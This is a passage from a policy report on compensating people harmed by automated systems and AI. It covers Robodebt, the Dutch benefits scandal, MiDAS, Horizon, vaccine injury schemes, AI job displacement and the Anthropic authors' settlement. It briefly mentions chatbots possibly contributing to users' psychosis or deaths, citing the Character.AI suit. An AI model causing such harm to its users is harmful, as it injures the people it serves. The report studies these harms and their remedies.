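The 6% is also a share of incidents rather than victims, so a scandal that hurt 400,000 people has the same weight as a fake video that cost nobody any money. Private settlements often stay out of the news, and some payments came too late to count. For example, the register includes Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, which was settled only in January 2026. The share is probably higher for serious harms, but even if it were three times as high, most incidents would end without payment.

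Finding out how many victims get money, and how much, requires looking at individual scandals. In four of the best documented, a government or government-owned company relied on a computer system that wrongly showed that people owed money.

| | What the system did | Machine learning? | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated welfare debts from average income | No | About 433,000 |
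| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Selected some claims for officials to check | Yes, but only for some of the victims | Tens of thousands of parents |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Applied fixed rules to find unemployment fraud | No | At least 20,000 |
| Horizon, United Kingdom | Kept the accounts of post office branches | No | More than 13,000 |

Three of the four used no machine learning, so they can't show how often newer AI systems make mistakes. They are still useful evidence about compensation, because someone wrongly accused of fraud needs much the same help whatever kind of program was involved.

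### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government took people's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months and correctly reported no income. The government would assume that they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no job, and that it had therefore overpaid them. It required anyone who couldn't explain the difference to repay the supposed overpayment.

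The law required officials to use people's actual fortnightly earnings. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion (The New Daily, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026), so it also fails on the net-benefit view.

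A welfare appeals tribunal had repeatedly rejected the averaging method, but the government kept using it. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case that legal aid lawyers had brought, and other victims began a class action. The next year the government started to refund what it had collected, mostly without asking people to apply. A 2021 settlement added A$112 million for interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

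A public inquiry then released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The documents supported a new allegation that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The victims reopened the case, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first settlement. Justice Beach approved the deal in June 2026.

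This second settlement will reach far fewer people than the refunds did. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned victims they had to register by March 6, 2026 or get nothing. Only 34.4% did, although the court later allowed some late registrations. Justice Beach thought the rate was neither impressive nor troubling, but he accepted that many victims probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Any money left over goes back to the government.

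People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving anything more. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. Victims can instead ask for an individual assessment and may receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for distress, plus compensation for other losses. For the first time, some relatives of people who died can also claim. The lawyers running the scheme expect to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and the others by July 2028, nearly nine years after Robodebt ended.

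The overhead is moderate, at up to about 25 cents for each dollar left for the victims. Lawyers receive A$13.5 million for the case and up to A$60 million for running the scheme, and the company that financed the case gets A$35 million. That company had put in only about A$6 million and had asked for A$71 million. But Justice Beach accepted that no other company was likely to have financed the case, so without this overhead the victims might not have received a second payment.

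### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefit in advance and could later demand it back. From 2013 it scored applications with a risk model that learned from past cases (a different system from SyRI), and officials checked the highest-scoring applications without being told the reasons for the scores. For some years the model gave higher scores to people who weren't Dutch citizens. Many other parents came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency. Much of the harm came from an all-or-nothing rule applied to both groups, under which parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

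The scandal came out slowly, first through a lawyer who spent years trying to get her clients' files, then through journalists and members of parliament. The government promised every victim at least €30,000 in December 2020 and resigned in January 2021.

Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to parliament. A quick first check had rejected 14,805 of them. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes a report by the newspaper NRC, based on seven people close to the process and internal emails, that the ministry had wrongly paid at least 20,000 parents. At €30,000 each, that comes to at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen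 onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which also delayed help for real victims, and that the parents who were wrongly paid don't have to repay the money.

A flat payment of €30,000 gives people a strong reason to apply. Someone who once had to repay €500 for a legitimate reason could honestly believe they qualified. Some of the 14,805 people rejected at the first check may be among the 20,000, so it is unclear how many real victims the check missed.

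The delays were severe. Courts set the agency that runs the scheme 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083 of them. About 20,000 parents have also claimed for losses beyond the standard payment, but only 3,300 of these claims were complete by the end of 2025. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the main foundation handling these claims was finishing about 300 a month and needed to finish at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. Four in five parents choose the foundation, where they can tell their story, although the ministry's online service can make an offer in a third of the time, which suggests that many of them care about being heard as well as about the money.

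Recognised victims received €40,400 on average, and about 60% got exactly €30,000. For further losses, the foundation paid an average of €72,937 and an official committee €26,000. The government says, in a document from Officiële Bekendmakingen, that these averages differ because the two deal with different groups of parents and take different approaches to causation. A family's payment may therefore depend partly on which one it chose.

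The cost of compensation could still grow. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one victim, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which €1.7 billion was standard compensation. The rest includes overhead, payments towards parents' debts and help from local councils. The agency's staff grew from 420 full-time posts in early 2021 to 2,320 in early 2025. If each post cost €100,000 a year, staff would have cost over 40 cents for every euro of standard compensation. Some staff worked on debts and other help, so overhead may be lower than this.

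### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013 Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment claims. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records, and sometimes spread wages evenly over several weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. It then sent questions to claimants, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If someone didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without an official reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

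Lawyers at legal clinics noticed the surge in accusations, and some of the accused sued in 2015. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings, reversed 93% of them, and refunded about $21 million.

Refunds did not make up for a bankruptcy or a lost home. When victims sought damages for such losses, Michigan argued that they had sued too late and that its constitution gave them no right to damages. The state's highest court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022. Michigan then agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. The money went only to people from whom the state had taken money, a smaller group than those it had wrongly accused in the reviewed cases. Split among everyone in that larger group, it would have been less than $1,000 each before legal fees.

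### The Post Office and Horizon

Fujitsu's Horizon software recorded sales and cash in British post office branches from 1999. Faults in the software made money seem to be missing. The Post Office's contracts required branch managers to cover such shortfalls, and many used their savings. The Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people, and some went to prison. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

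In 2019, 555 managers who had sued the Post Office won a settlement of £57.75 million. About £46 million went to their lawyers and the company that had financed the case, leaving roughly £12 million for the victims. In the same month as the settlement, a judge ruled that the Post Office's Horizon software had contained serious faults, but most of the public took little notice until a television drama aired in January 2024. Parliament cancelled hundreds of convictions that May.

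Payments have since been much larger. By the end of July 2026, more than 13,300 people had received about £1,666 million, an average of £125,000 each, according to the British business department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). In the largest scheme, the Post Office had settled 12,260 of 14,609 claims. It had received only 2,417 claims by March 2021, a few months after the scheme's original deadline. Strictly enforcing that deadline would have excluded more than 80% of the people who eventually claimed. This is a reason to worry about the two thirds of Robodebt victims who didn't register in time.

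The Post Office resolved eight times as many claims in its largest scheme in 2025 as in 2024 (Asian Trader, 2026). It had given claimants a dedicated contact and made other changes to speed up the process. A fixed offer of £75,000, which people can accept without a full assessment of their losses, probably helped too. More than 9,300 people have taken a fixed sum. The Post Office has also paid about £120 million in top-ups to people who had settled earlier, which suggests that many of the first payments were too low.

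The department's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) shows legal and professional costs of about 11% of payments to victims, not counting the schemes' other running costs. For people with convictions, the figure was 36% in a scheme run by the Post Office and 6% in a later one that the department runs. The change of management may not be the main reason for the difference, because many of the earlier claims began before there was a fixed offer and lawyers had to work out each person's losses.

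### The American vaccine programme

All the schemes above began after a scandal, whereas the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program was in place before most of the injuries it covers. Congress created it in 1986 because lawsuits were driving companies out of vaccine production. Some people now want to copy it for AI. A vaccine tax pays for the programme. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25. Injured people must apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer.

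The programme uses an *injury table*, which lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. For example, if someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a listed vaccine, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. People whose injury isn't on the table have to prove causation themselves, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless.

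By mid-2025 the programme had decided about 25,000 claims since 1988 and paid roughly half of them, at a total cost of about $5.4 billion. These figures don't show what share of victims it pays, because some victims never apply and some rejected claimants had injuries that a vaccine didn't cause. The government counts about one compensated person per million doses in recent years.

The programme covers medical care and lost earnings, but it pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. Congress set both limits in 1986 and has not linked them to inflation, which would have raised each above $700,000 by now. A 2023 bill that did not pass would have raised both to $600,000 and allowed more than the current eight *special masters*, the officials who decide claims.

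Congress wanted quick decisions, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average. Thousands of unsuccessful claims about autism had raised that average, and newer claims moved faster. Claimants' lawyers have received a little over a tenth as much as their clients. The programme usually pays these lawyers even if the claim fails, so people with uncertain cases can still find a lawyer. The government's lawyers, doctors and special masters add to the overhead.

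The health secretary can change the injury table by regulation, so the programme depends on politics. In 2017 the government added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections, and these soon became one of the most common claims. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration issued a rule to remove them from the table, but the Biden administration cancelled it before it took effect. In July 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, called the programme broken and promised to fix it.

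Claims about Covid-19 vaccines went to a separate American programme with much stricter terms. People had to apply within a year, and the programme had no injury table for these vaccines and didn't pay for lawyers or for pain and suffering. By mid-2025 it had received more than 13,000 claims about Covid vaccines and treatments and had paid only a few dozen. Many of the claims may have been weak, but the contrast suggests that a no-fault scheme can be as hard to use as a court.

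### What reaches the victims of a lawsuit

The best recent estimate, from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform report *Tort Costs in America* (2022), is that 53 cents of every dollar spent on ordinary American injury claims reaches the claimants. The rest goes to lawyers on both sides and to insurers' expenses and profits. The Chamber represents businesses, which benefit if lawsuits look wasteful, but the research organisation RAND found an even lower share for asbestos cases, about 42 cents. Lawsuits over AI may be more like asbestos cases than car accident claims, because they also involve costly experts and disputes about causation.

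If 53 cents of each dollar spent reach the claimants, overhead is about 89 cents for each dollar they receive. In the worked example, paying the losers $150 million through lawsuits would cost another $133 million, bringing the total to $83 million more than the users gain. At Robodebt's rate of 25 cents of overhead per dollar received, the overhead would be about $37 million, and the deployment would still leave a net gain of $13 million. Michelman's settlement costs can therefore determine whether a deployment should go ahead.

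### Why some schemes paid and others stalled

The wait in this table runs from the end of the harmful practice until most of the payments had been made, except for the vaccine programme, where it starts from the claim.

| | Who got paid | Wait | Average payment | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt refunds | Nearly everyone who had repaid a debt | About a year | About A$2,000 | Not known |
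| Robodebt, second settlement | About a third registered | 7 to 9 years | About A$3,500 | 25% |
| Dutch parents | 43,753, perhaps 20,000 wrongly | Up to 8 years | €40,400 | Not known |
| MiDAS settlement | Some of those wrongly accused | More than 8 years | Not known | Not known |
| Horizon | More than 13,300 people | About 10 years | £125,000 | 11%, legal costs only |
| Vaccine programme | About half of claimants | Often several years | Roughly $400,000 | Over 10% |

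The Robodebt refunds were the fastest and reached the largest share of victims. The government knew from its own records whose money it had taken and how much, so most people didn't have to do anything. When the second settlement required them to register, about two thirds did not. That share is so large that the paperwork probably excluded many people, though some may have thought a small payment wasn't worth the effort.

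Schemes also pay faster when victims don't have to prove every loss, as with the fixed sums for Horizon. But a fixed A$1,750 is too little for someone who became seriously ill, so a fair scheme has to let people ask for more. A high flat sum with a loose test of who is a victim overpays some people, as the Dutch government found. Fixed payments work best when records already show who was harmed and only the size of the loss is in doubt.

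Those records usually belong to the organisation that caused the harm. The Post Office had the data that could have cleared its managers, and Dutch parents and their lawyers waited an average of 91 days in 2025 for the agency to prepare a file. In Australia, documents released by the inquiry made the second settlement possible. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system and found that organisations often avoided scrutiny, denied the harm or delayed. The study chose well-documented cases, so it can't show how common this is. It also found that winning a promise seldom ended the dispute, and the 14,083 missed court deadlines in the Netherlands are an example.

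It is less certain how much it matters whether the wrongdoer runs the scheme. The Post Office had a conflict of interest, and its early offers were too low, but it later settled thousands of claims quickly. Dutch parents applied to an agency of the finance ministry, the same ministry that had been responsible for the tax authority, and many had to go to court to get a decision. In Australia, the victims' own law firm runs the second settlement under a judge's supervision. This avoids the wrongdoer's conflict of interest, but the firm earns more if the work takes longer, so the judge ordered regular reports on its costs. An independent appeal and a deadline with real penalties may matter more than who runs the scheme.

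All four scandals involved governments or a government-owned company, which could afford to pay and faced pressure from voters. All four also became public. These figures don't include people who never found out that a program had wrongly refused them a loan or a job.

An agency that falsely accused people of fraud can use its records to identify whom it accused and what it took, then pay them compensation. A chatbot company can't simply send money to everyone it harmed, because chat logs often can't show whether the chatbot caused a user's psychosis or death.

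## Should lost jobs and lost income from creative work be compensated?

The victims of Robodebt and Horizon lost money because of mistakes, but people who lose work to an AI system can lose as much even when the system does exactly what its maker promised. Courts normally award them nothing unless the company broke a legal rule, such as copyright.

### Why the law lets competitors cause losses

In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester, England, sued a man who had opened a rival school, complaining that their fee per child had fallen from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The judges accepted that the schoolmasters had lost money but found that their rival had done them no legal wrong. English and American courts still take roughly this position, with exceptions for fraud, monopoly and similar abuses.

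Economists defend the rule on the grounds that the money a worker loses goes to customers. Suppose a translator does 500 jobs a year at $100 each. An AI service begins to do them for $10 each, which just covers its costs, so the customers save $45,000 a year. The translator loses $50,000 in fees but uses the free time to earn $30,000 elsewhere, for a loss of $20,000. The net gain is $25,000, and all of the translator's loss has become savings for the customers. Economists call such a loss a *pecuniary externality* because it reaches people only through prices. Noise from a turbine is different, because the neighbours' lost sleep does not benefit anyone else.

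The net gain depends on the translator finding other work. If the translator earns nothing in the freed time and puts no value on it, the loss is $50,000 and the change fails the Kaldor–Hicks test by $5,000. That is unlikely when one trade shrinks and others are hiring, but it would be more likely if AI replaced workers in many occupations at once.

A general duty to pay would also protect established businesses from competition. In the example, the AI service could compensate the translator in full by charging $50 a job, and its customers would still save money. But a newcomer would have to set aside money for claims before it had any customers, and every established firm that lost business would have a reason to blame the newcomer. Most people gain from competition as buyers in far more markets than they work in, so by Michelman's fairness test they can usually accept a rule that nobody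 has to pay for taking customers from a rival.

### When the loss is a career

That reasoning is weaker for someone who loses an occupation in middle age. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) studied American men who had held their jobs for at least three years and then lost them in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, these men lost earnings worth 1.4 years of their old pay if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8%. For someone on $60,000 a year, that is a loss of $84,000 to $168,000, which cheaper translations and chatbots won't make up for.

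People can't easily insure themselves against losing jobs or creative income to AI. Those who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy a policy, and an insurer would face thousands of claims at once if a new AI model made a whole occupation cheaper to automate. A government can cope with both problems because it can make everyone contribute. It also has a practical reason to pay, because workers who expect help may resist useful technology less.

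The main objection is that AI is only one of many reasons people lose their jobs. A worker whose factory closes because fashions have changed may be just as badly off as one replaced by a chatbot. This is a good argument for helping everyone who loses a long-held job. It makes a programme only for people who lose their jobs to AI harder to justify, but it doesn't show that they should get nothing.

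### What has happened to young workers

Researchers in three countries have compared jobs that AI can largely do with jobs that it can't, starting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| | Young people in the most exposed jobs | Young people in less exposed jobs | Wider picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, employment to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% | Up 6% at all ages |
| France, permanent hires to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% | No clear difference in headcount between heavy users of AI and other firms |
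| Canada, hiring rate to mid-2026 | From 3.2% to 3% | From 4% to 3.3% | No broad evidence that AI has cut hiring |

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the source of the American figures, which are based on payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Since 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 11% in jobs exposed to AI and grown by 10% in other jobs. Their employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in other jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline among young workers is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

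Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown that AI caused the gap between the two groups of jobs. Some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys and when they account for the education each job requires. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that an earlier version of the study, which reported a 16% decline, had misdiagnosed the problem. However, the gap remains after excluding technology firms and allowing for higher interest rates, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

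In France, young people are getting about 75,000 fewer permanent jobs a year in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, but their departures from such jobs are also down 23%. The drop in departures helps explain why *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found no discernible fall in the total number of employees, even though people without a job are finding it harder to get one. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect.

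The Canadian figures are evidence against AI as the cause of the decline in youth hiring, because hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) quotes Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Statistics Canada study, who lists American tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth among the other possible causes. Hiring for coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had risen above 5% during the pandemic, so companies may have hired too many people then. The Bank of Canada, however, finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work, which hiring rates alone may not show.

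These findings are more consistent than they first seem. None of the three countries shows a large overall loss of jobs, and the strongest evidence of harm concerns young people whom employers would otherwise have hired. AI is plausibly part of the reason in the United States and France, but the evidence is too weak to show how much of the gap it caused.

### Why nobody can list the people who lost out

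Employers know which workers they lay off, but when they hire fewer people, they have no record of whom they would have hired. Suppose 1,000 graduates apply for 500 jobs, and AI reduces the jobs to 400. Employers now turn away 600 people, 500 of whom they would have turned away anyway. Without other evidence, the chance that any one of the 600 would have been hired if not for AI is one in six, far below the 50% that a court would require.

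Each person's loss is also hard to measure. A graduate who would have become a programmer may have a worse job for life, or may find an equally good one after six months. A scheme that paid all 600 people the same amount would mostly pay those whose situation had not changed.

Layoffs are easier to trace, but the employer's explanation may be wrong. The French Treasury warns that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. If workers could claim money only when their employer blamed AI, some employers would do so as a favour to the workers they were dismissing. But an employer that had to contribute to the payments would have an incentive to blame something else.

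### How the United States paid workers who lost out to imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest American precedent. Congress created it in 1962, when President Kennedy was seeking power to cut tariffs. Kennedy argued that if the nation chose freer trade for everyone's benefit, the workers it hurt should not have to bear the whole burden.

At least three workers, or their union, employer or state officials, could petition the Department of Labor. An investigator then decided whether imports, or a move of production abroad, had contributed importantly to the layoffs. If so, everyone who lost a job there for that reason could apply for retraining, longer income support, and help with the costs of looking for work or moving. Workers didn't have to prove individually that imports had cost them their jobs, which solved much of the problem of causation, at least for employees.

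Usually fewer than half of the workers covered by the US Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) programme took part. The programme was also small compared with the damage. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) found that in areas that competed with Chinese imports, disability payments rose more than 30 times as much as TAA payments. Many people who lost out to trade evidently ended up on benefits unrelated to trade.

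Workers who did get help seem to have gained a lot. Benjamin Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, followed about 300,000 workers whose petitions were assigned to investigators more or less at random. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so similar workers had different chances of getting help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one investigator approves 80% of petitions and another 60%, and the first one's workers go on to earn $10,000 more on average. The extra 20% who were approved must account for the whole difference, so approval must have raised their earnings by an average of $10,000 ÷ 0.2, or $50,000.

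Hyman estimated about $50,000 in extra earnings over ten years, though the yearly gain had faded to nothing by the end. The estimate applies to borderline petitions, on which investigators might disagree, and workers with very strong or very weak cases could have gained more or less. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants earned less over four years than similar workers who didn't take part. But four years is a short period when people may spend two of them in training. The participants may also have had worse prospects from the start, a problem that Hyman's method handles better.

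Congress let the programme lapse on July 1, 2022, amid a wider dispute over trade policy, and the department stopped approving new groups of workers. A programme with decent evidence behind it therefore ended five months before ChatGPT came out. Its history also shows that workers can't count on compensation that depends on Congress renewing it.

### Wage insurance, levies and a count of lost jobs

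Some proposals would extend the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) model to AI. Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill to cover workers who lose their jobs to automation, and Anthropic included similar assistance for workers displaced by AI in a list of policy ideas in October 2025. Officials would have to decide whether AI had contributed importantly to a layoff, which is harder than checking import figures. Most of the young people in the American data would get nothing because they were never laid off.

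*Wage insurance* pays people part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 and over who earned less than $50,000 in the new job. It covered half of the lost pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone who went from $60,000 to $45,000 would have received $7,500 a year and reached the limit after 16 months. The Obama White House recommended wage insurance in a 2016 report on AI and automation.

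Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the extra taxes they paid covered the cost of the scheme. Because payments start only when a worker takes a job, wage insurance partly answers the worry that compensation keeps people from adjusting. But it requires an old wage to compare with the new one, so it does nothing for a graduate who never got a first job.

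Other politicians and executives have focused on who should pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2025 that AI companies might give the government about 3% of their revenue from each use of a model to redistribute. That October, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund that AI companies would pay into for retraining and other public needs.

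A 3% levy would raise $3 billion from every $100 billion of revenue, enough to pay the full $10,000 of wage insurance to 300,000 people. But it would also fall on a hospital that uses AI to read scans and lays nobody off. A tax on replacing workers would be better targeted but easy to avoid, since a company can replace people gradually by not filling vacancies. Neither tax settles who should get the money. If nobody can identify the people who lost out, the payments will tend to become ordinary redistribution, which Kaplow and Shavell would leave to the income tax.

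In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report how many people they had laid off because of AI and how many positions they had decided not to fill. These reports would cost little and might eventually show whether the Stanford gap reflects decisions about AI. But they would give only totals, whose accuracy would depend on companies being honest about their reasons.

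### What Anthropic paid authors for

Authors have a stronger legal position because copyright forbids copying their books without permission unless an exception applies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued over books Anthropic had used to train Claude, and Judge William Alsup ruled on the company's conduct in June 2025.

| What Anthropic did | Judge Alsup's ruling |
|---|---|
| Trained models on books | Fair use, so lawful without permission |
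| Bought printed books and scanned them | Fair use |
| Downloaded pirated copies to keep in a permanent library | Not fair use |

*Fair use* is the American copyright exception that allows copying for purposes such as comment, research or making something new. The ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over piracy. American law lets a jury award between $750 and $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, without proof of lost sales. For about 482,000 works, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work.

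A large share of the books it had downloaded didn't qualify. The settlement covered only works with a standard book identifier whose owners had registered the copyright in time, which left out many self-published and foreign authors. The $3,000 is also before legal fees, and authors of trade books usually split it with their publishers, so many will receive less than $1,500.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, about ten and a half months after the deal, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that she overruled all 53 objections. According to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*, she had earlier hesitated over the deal and pressed the authors' lawyers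 to explain their fees. She granted their fee request only in part.

The 91% claims rate must partly reflect the list of titles, publishers' ability to file claims for thousands of books at once, and a sum large enough to justify the paperwork. The owners of only 1,802 works, about 0.4% of the total, opted out of the settlement and kept their right to sue.

Payment has been slower. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported that cheques could go out in August 2026 at the earliest, and much later if anyone appealed. Anthropic is also paying into the fund in four instalments, the last due in 2027. Even so, authors will probably wait far less time than the victims of any of the four government scandals did.

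### Piracy is not the same as lost income

Anthropic's settlement paid for illegal copying, not for readers or commissions that authors lost to AI. If Anthropic had bought and scanned a novelist's books, she would have received nothing, even if readers turned to AI-written novels instead of hers. The copyright owner of a book that no longer sold could get the full $3,000.

Alsup rejected the idea that copyright protects authors from such competition. He compared their complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well could lead to competing books. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because teaching children doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. Chhabria thought that flooding the market in this way could often make training unlawful, but he ruled for Meta because the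 authors in that case had offered too little evidence of it.

The two judges disagreed about whether AI competition is the ordinary kind that the Gloucester schoolmasters had to accept. Chhabria has a point that the AI company built its product from its rivals' work, which the new schoolmaster did not. But human writers also learn from the books they later compete with, and copyright has never given authors control over everything a reader learns. Anthropic's settlement leaves the question open.

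Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelance writers on a large online marketplace earned about 5% less per month after ChatGPT's release. This is an average, and some writers may have lost nearly all their work. In a study of Canada's cultural industries, Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026) could not separate the effects of AI from older trends and other economic forces.

### Replacing permission with a set price

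Under a *compulsory licence*, anyone may use a protected work without permission if they pay a price set by law or an official body. This turns copyright from a property rule into a liability rule. The United States has had such a licence for music since 1909, when it began to let anyone pay a fixed fee to record a song that its owner had already allowed someone else to record.

A committee of India's industry department proposed the same approach for AI in December 2025. Its plan would work as follows:

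- Developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and owners could not refuse.
- Developers would pay a share of their revenue once they started to earn money from the model.
- A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which the courts could review.
- A single non-profit body would collect the money and pass it on to owners through existing copyright societies and similar groups.

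The plan is still a proposal, and India's parliament would have to change the Copyright Act to put it into effect. The department took public comments until early February 2026. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented and asked that AI developers have the right to train on copyrighted works for free unless the owner objects.

The best argument for a compulsory licence is that no developer can bargain with millions of authors. Large publishers can already sell access to their archives, while poets and local newspapers would wait a long time for an offer. Under a single licence, they would be paid too, and a small developer could use the same books as a rich one.

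A compulsory licence would take away owners' right to refuse, which matters to writers who don't want their work in a chatbot at any price. The official rate could also be too low. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors an optional three-year AI licence for $5,000 a title, half of it for the author. This suggests that voluntary deals can work for established books. In 2025 the US Copyright Office recommended that the government let this market develop before considering compulsory licensing.

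Dividing the money would be difficult as well. If developers paid 1% of $50 billion in revenue, the fund would have $500 million. An equal split among ten million works would pay $50 for each. The fund could pay more for popular books, but then most of the money would go to authors who were already doing well. Engineers usually can't trace a chatbot's answer to particular books, so it would be hard to pay according to each book's influence. A licence fee is a fair price for using someone's work, but it would do little for an illustrator who has lost most of her income.

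### Why authors got paid first

| | Authors and artists | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right | Copyright in existing works | Usually none to a job or to future customers |
| Who lost | Titles and owners can be listed | People who lost jobs can be listed, but not those whom employers never hired |
| What they must show | That the company copied the work unlawfully | That AI caused the loss |
| Amount at stake for each | About $3,000 a work in *Bartz* | Often more than a year's pay |
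| Main source of payment | Lawsuits and licences | A government programme, if one exists |

The people most likely to be paid are therefore not the ones who have lost most. An author who received $1,500 for a pirated book may have lost nothing else, whereas a 50-year-old translator who can't find work has lost far more and has no one to sue. This mismatch results from how property law developed, and it is hard to defend on the compensation view, which ties payment to the size of the loss.

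Workers also help build the systems that compete with them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant trained on thousands of customer service conversations. It helped new agents most, largely by passing on what the best agents did. The best agents got no extra pay for their contribution, and their employer owned the transcripts.

Many artists are in the same position, because American law usually treats what employees create at work as their employer's property. If a games company licenses its archive to an AI developer and then dismisses the artists who drew it, the company collects the fee.

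## Options for paying people harmed by AI

Illustrators and translators who lose work to AI usually have no legal claim, and many people whom AI injures have a claim but can't prove it. Lawmakers, researchers and campaign groups have proposed several ways to compensate more of the people AI harms. Most of the proposals cover injury or damage, so they would do little for someone who has only lost customers.

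*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation on AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), distinguishes three approaches: assigning blame to deter harm, letting markets govern the risk, and getting relief to victims quickly. These approaches can conflict. For example, finding out whether a company was careless takes time, so victims have to wait unless someone pays them first.

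### Making developers pay without proof of fault

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability on developers of the most powerful models. An injured person would have to show that a model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless or that the model was defective. The developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. It also couldn't use its terms of service to limit its liability or force users into arbitration.

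The bill covers only harm on a catastrophic scale, which means at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something similarly vital to the state
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

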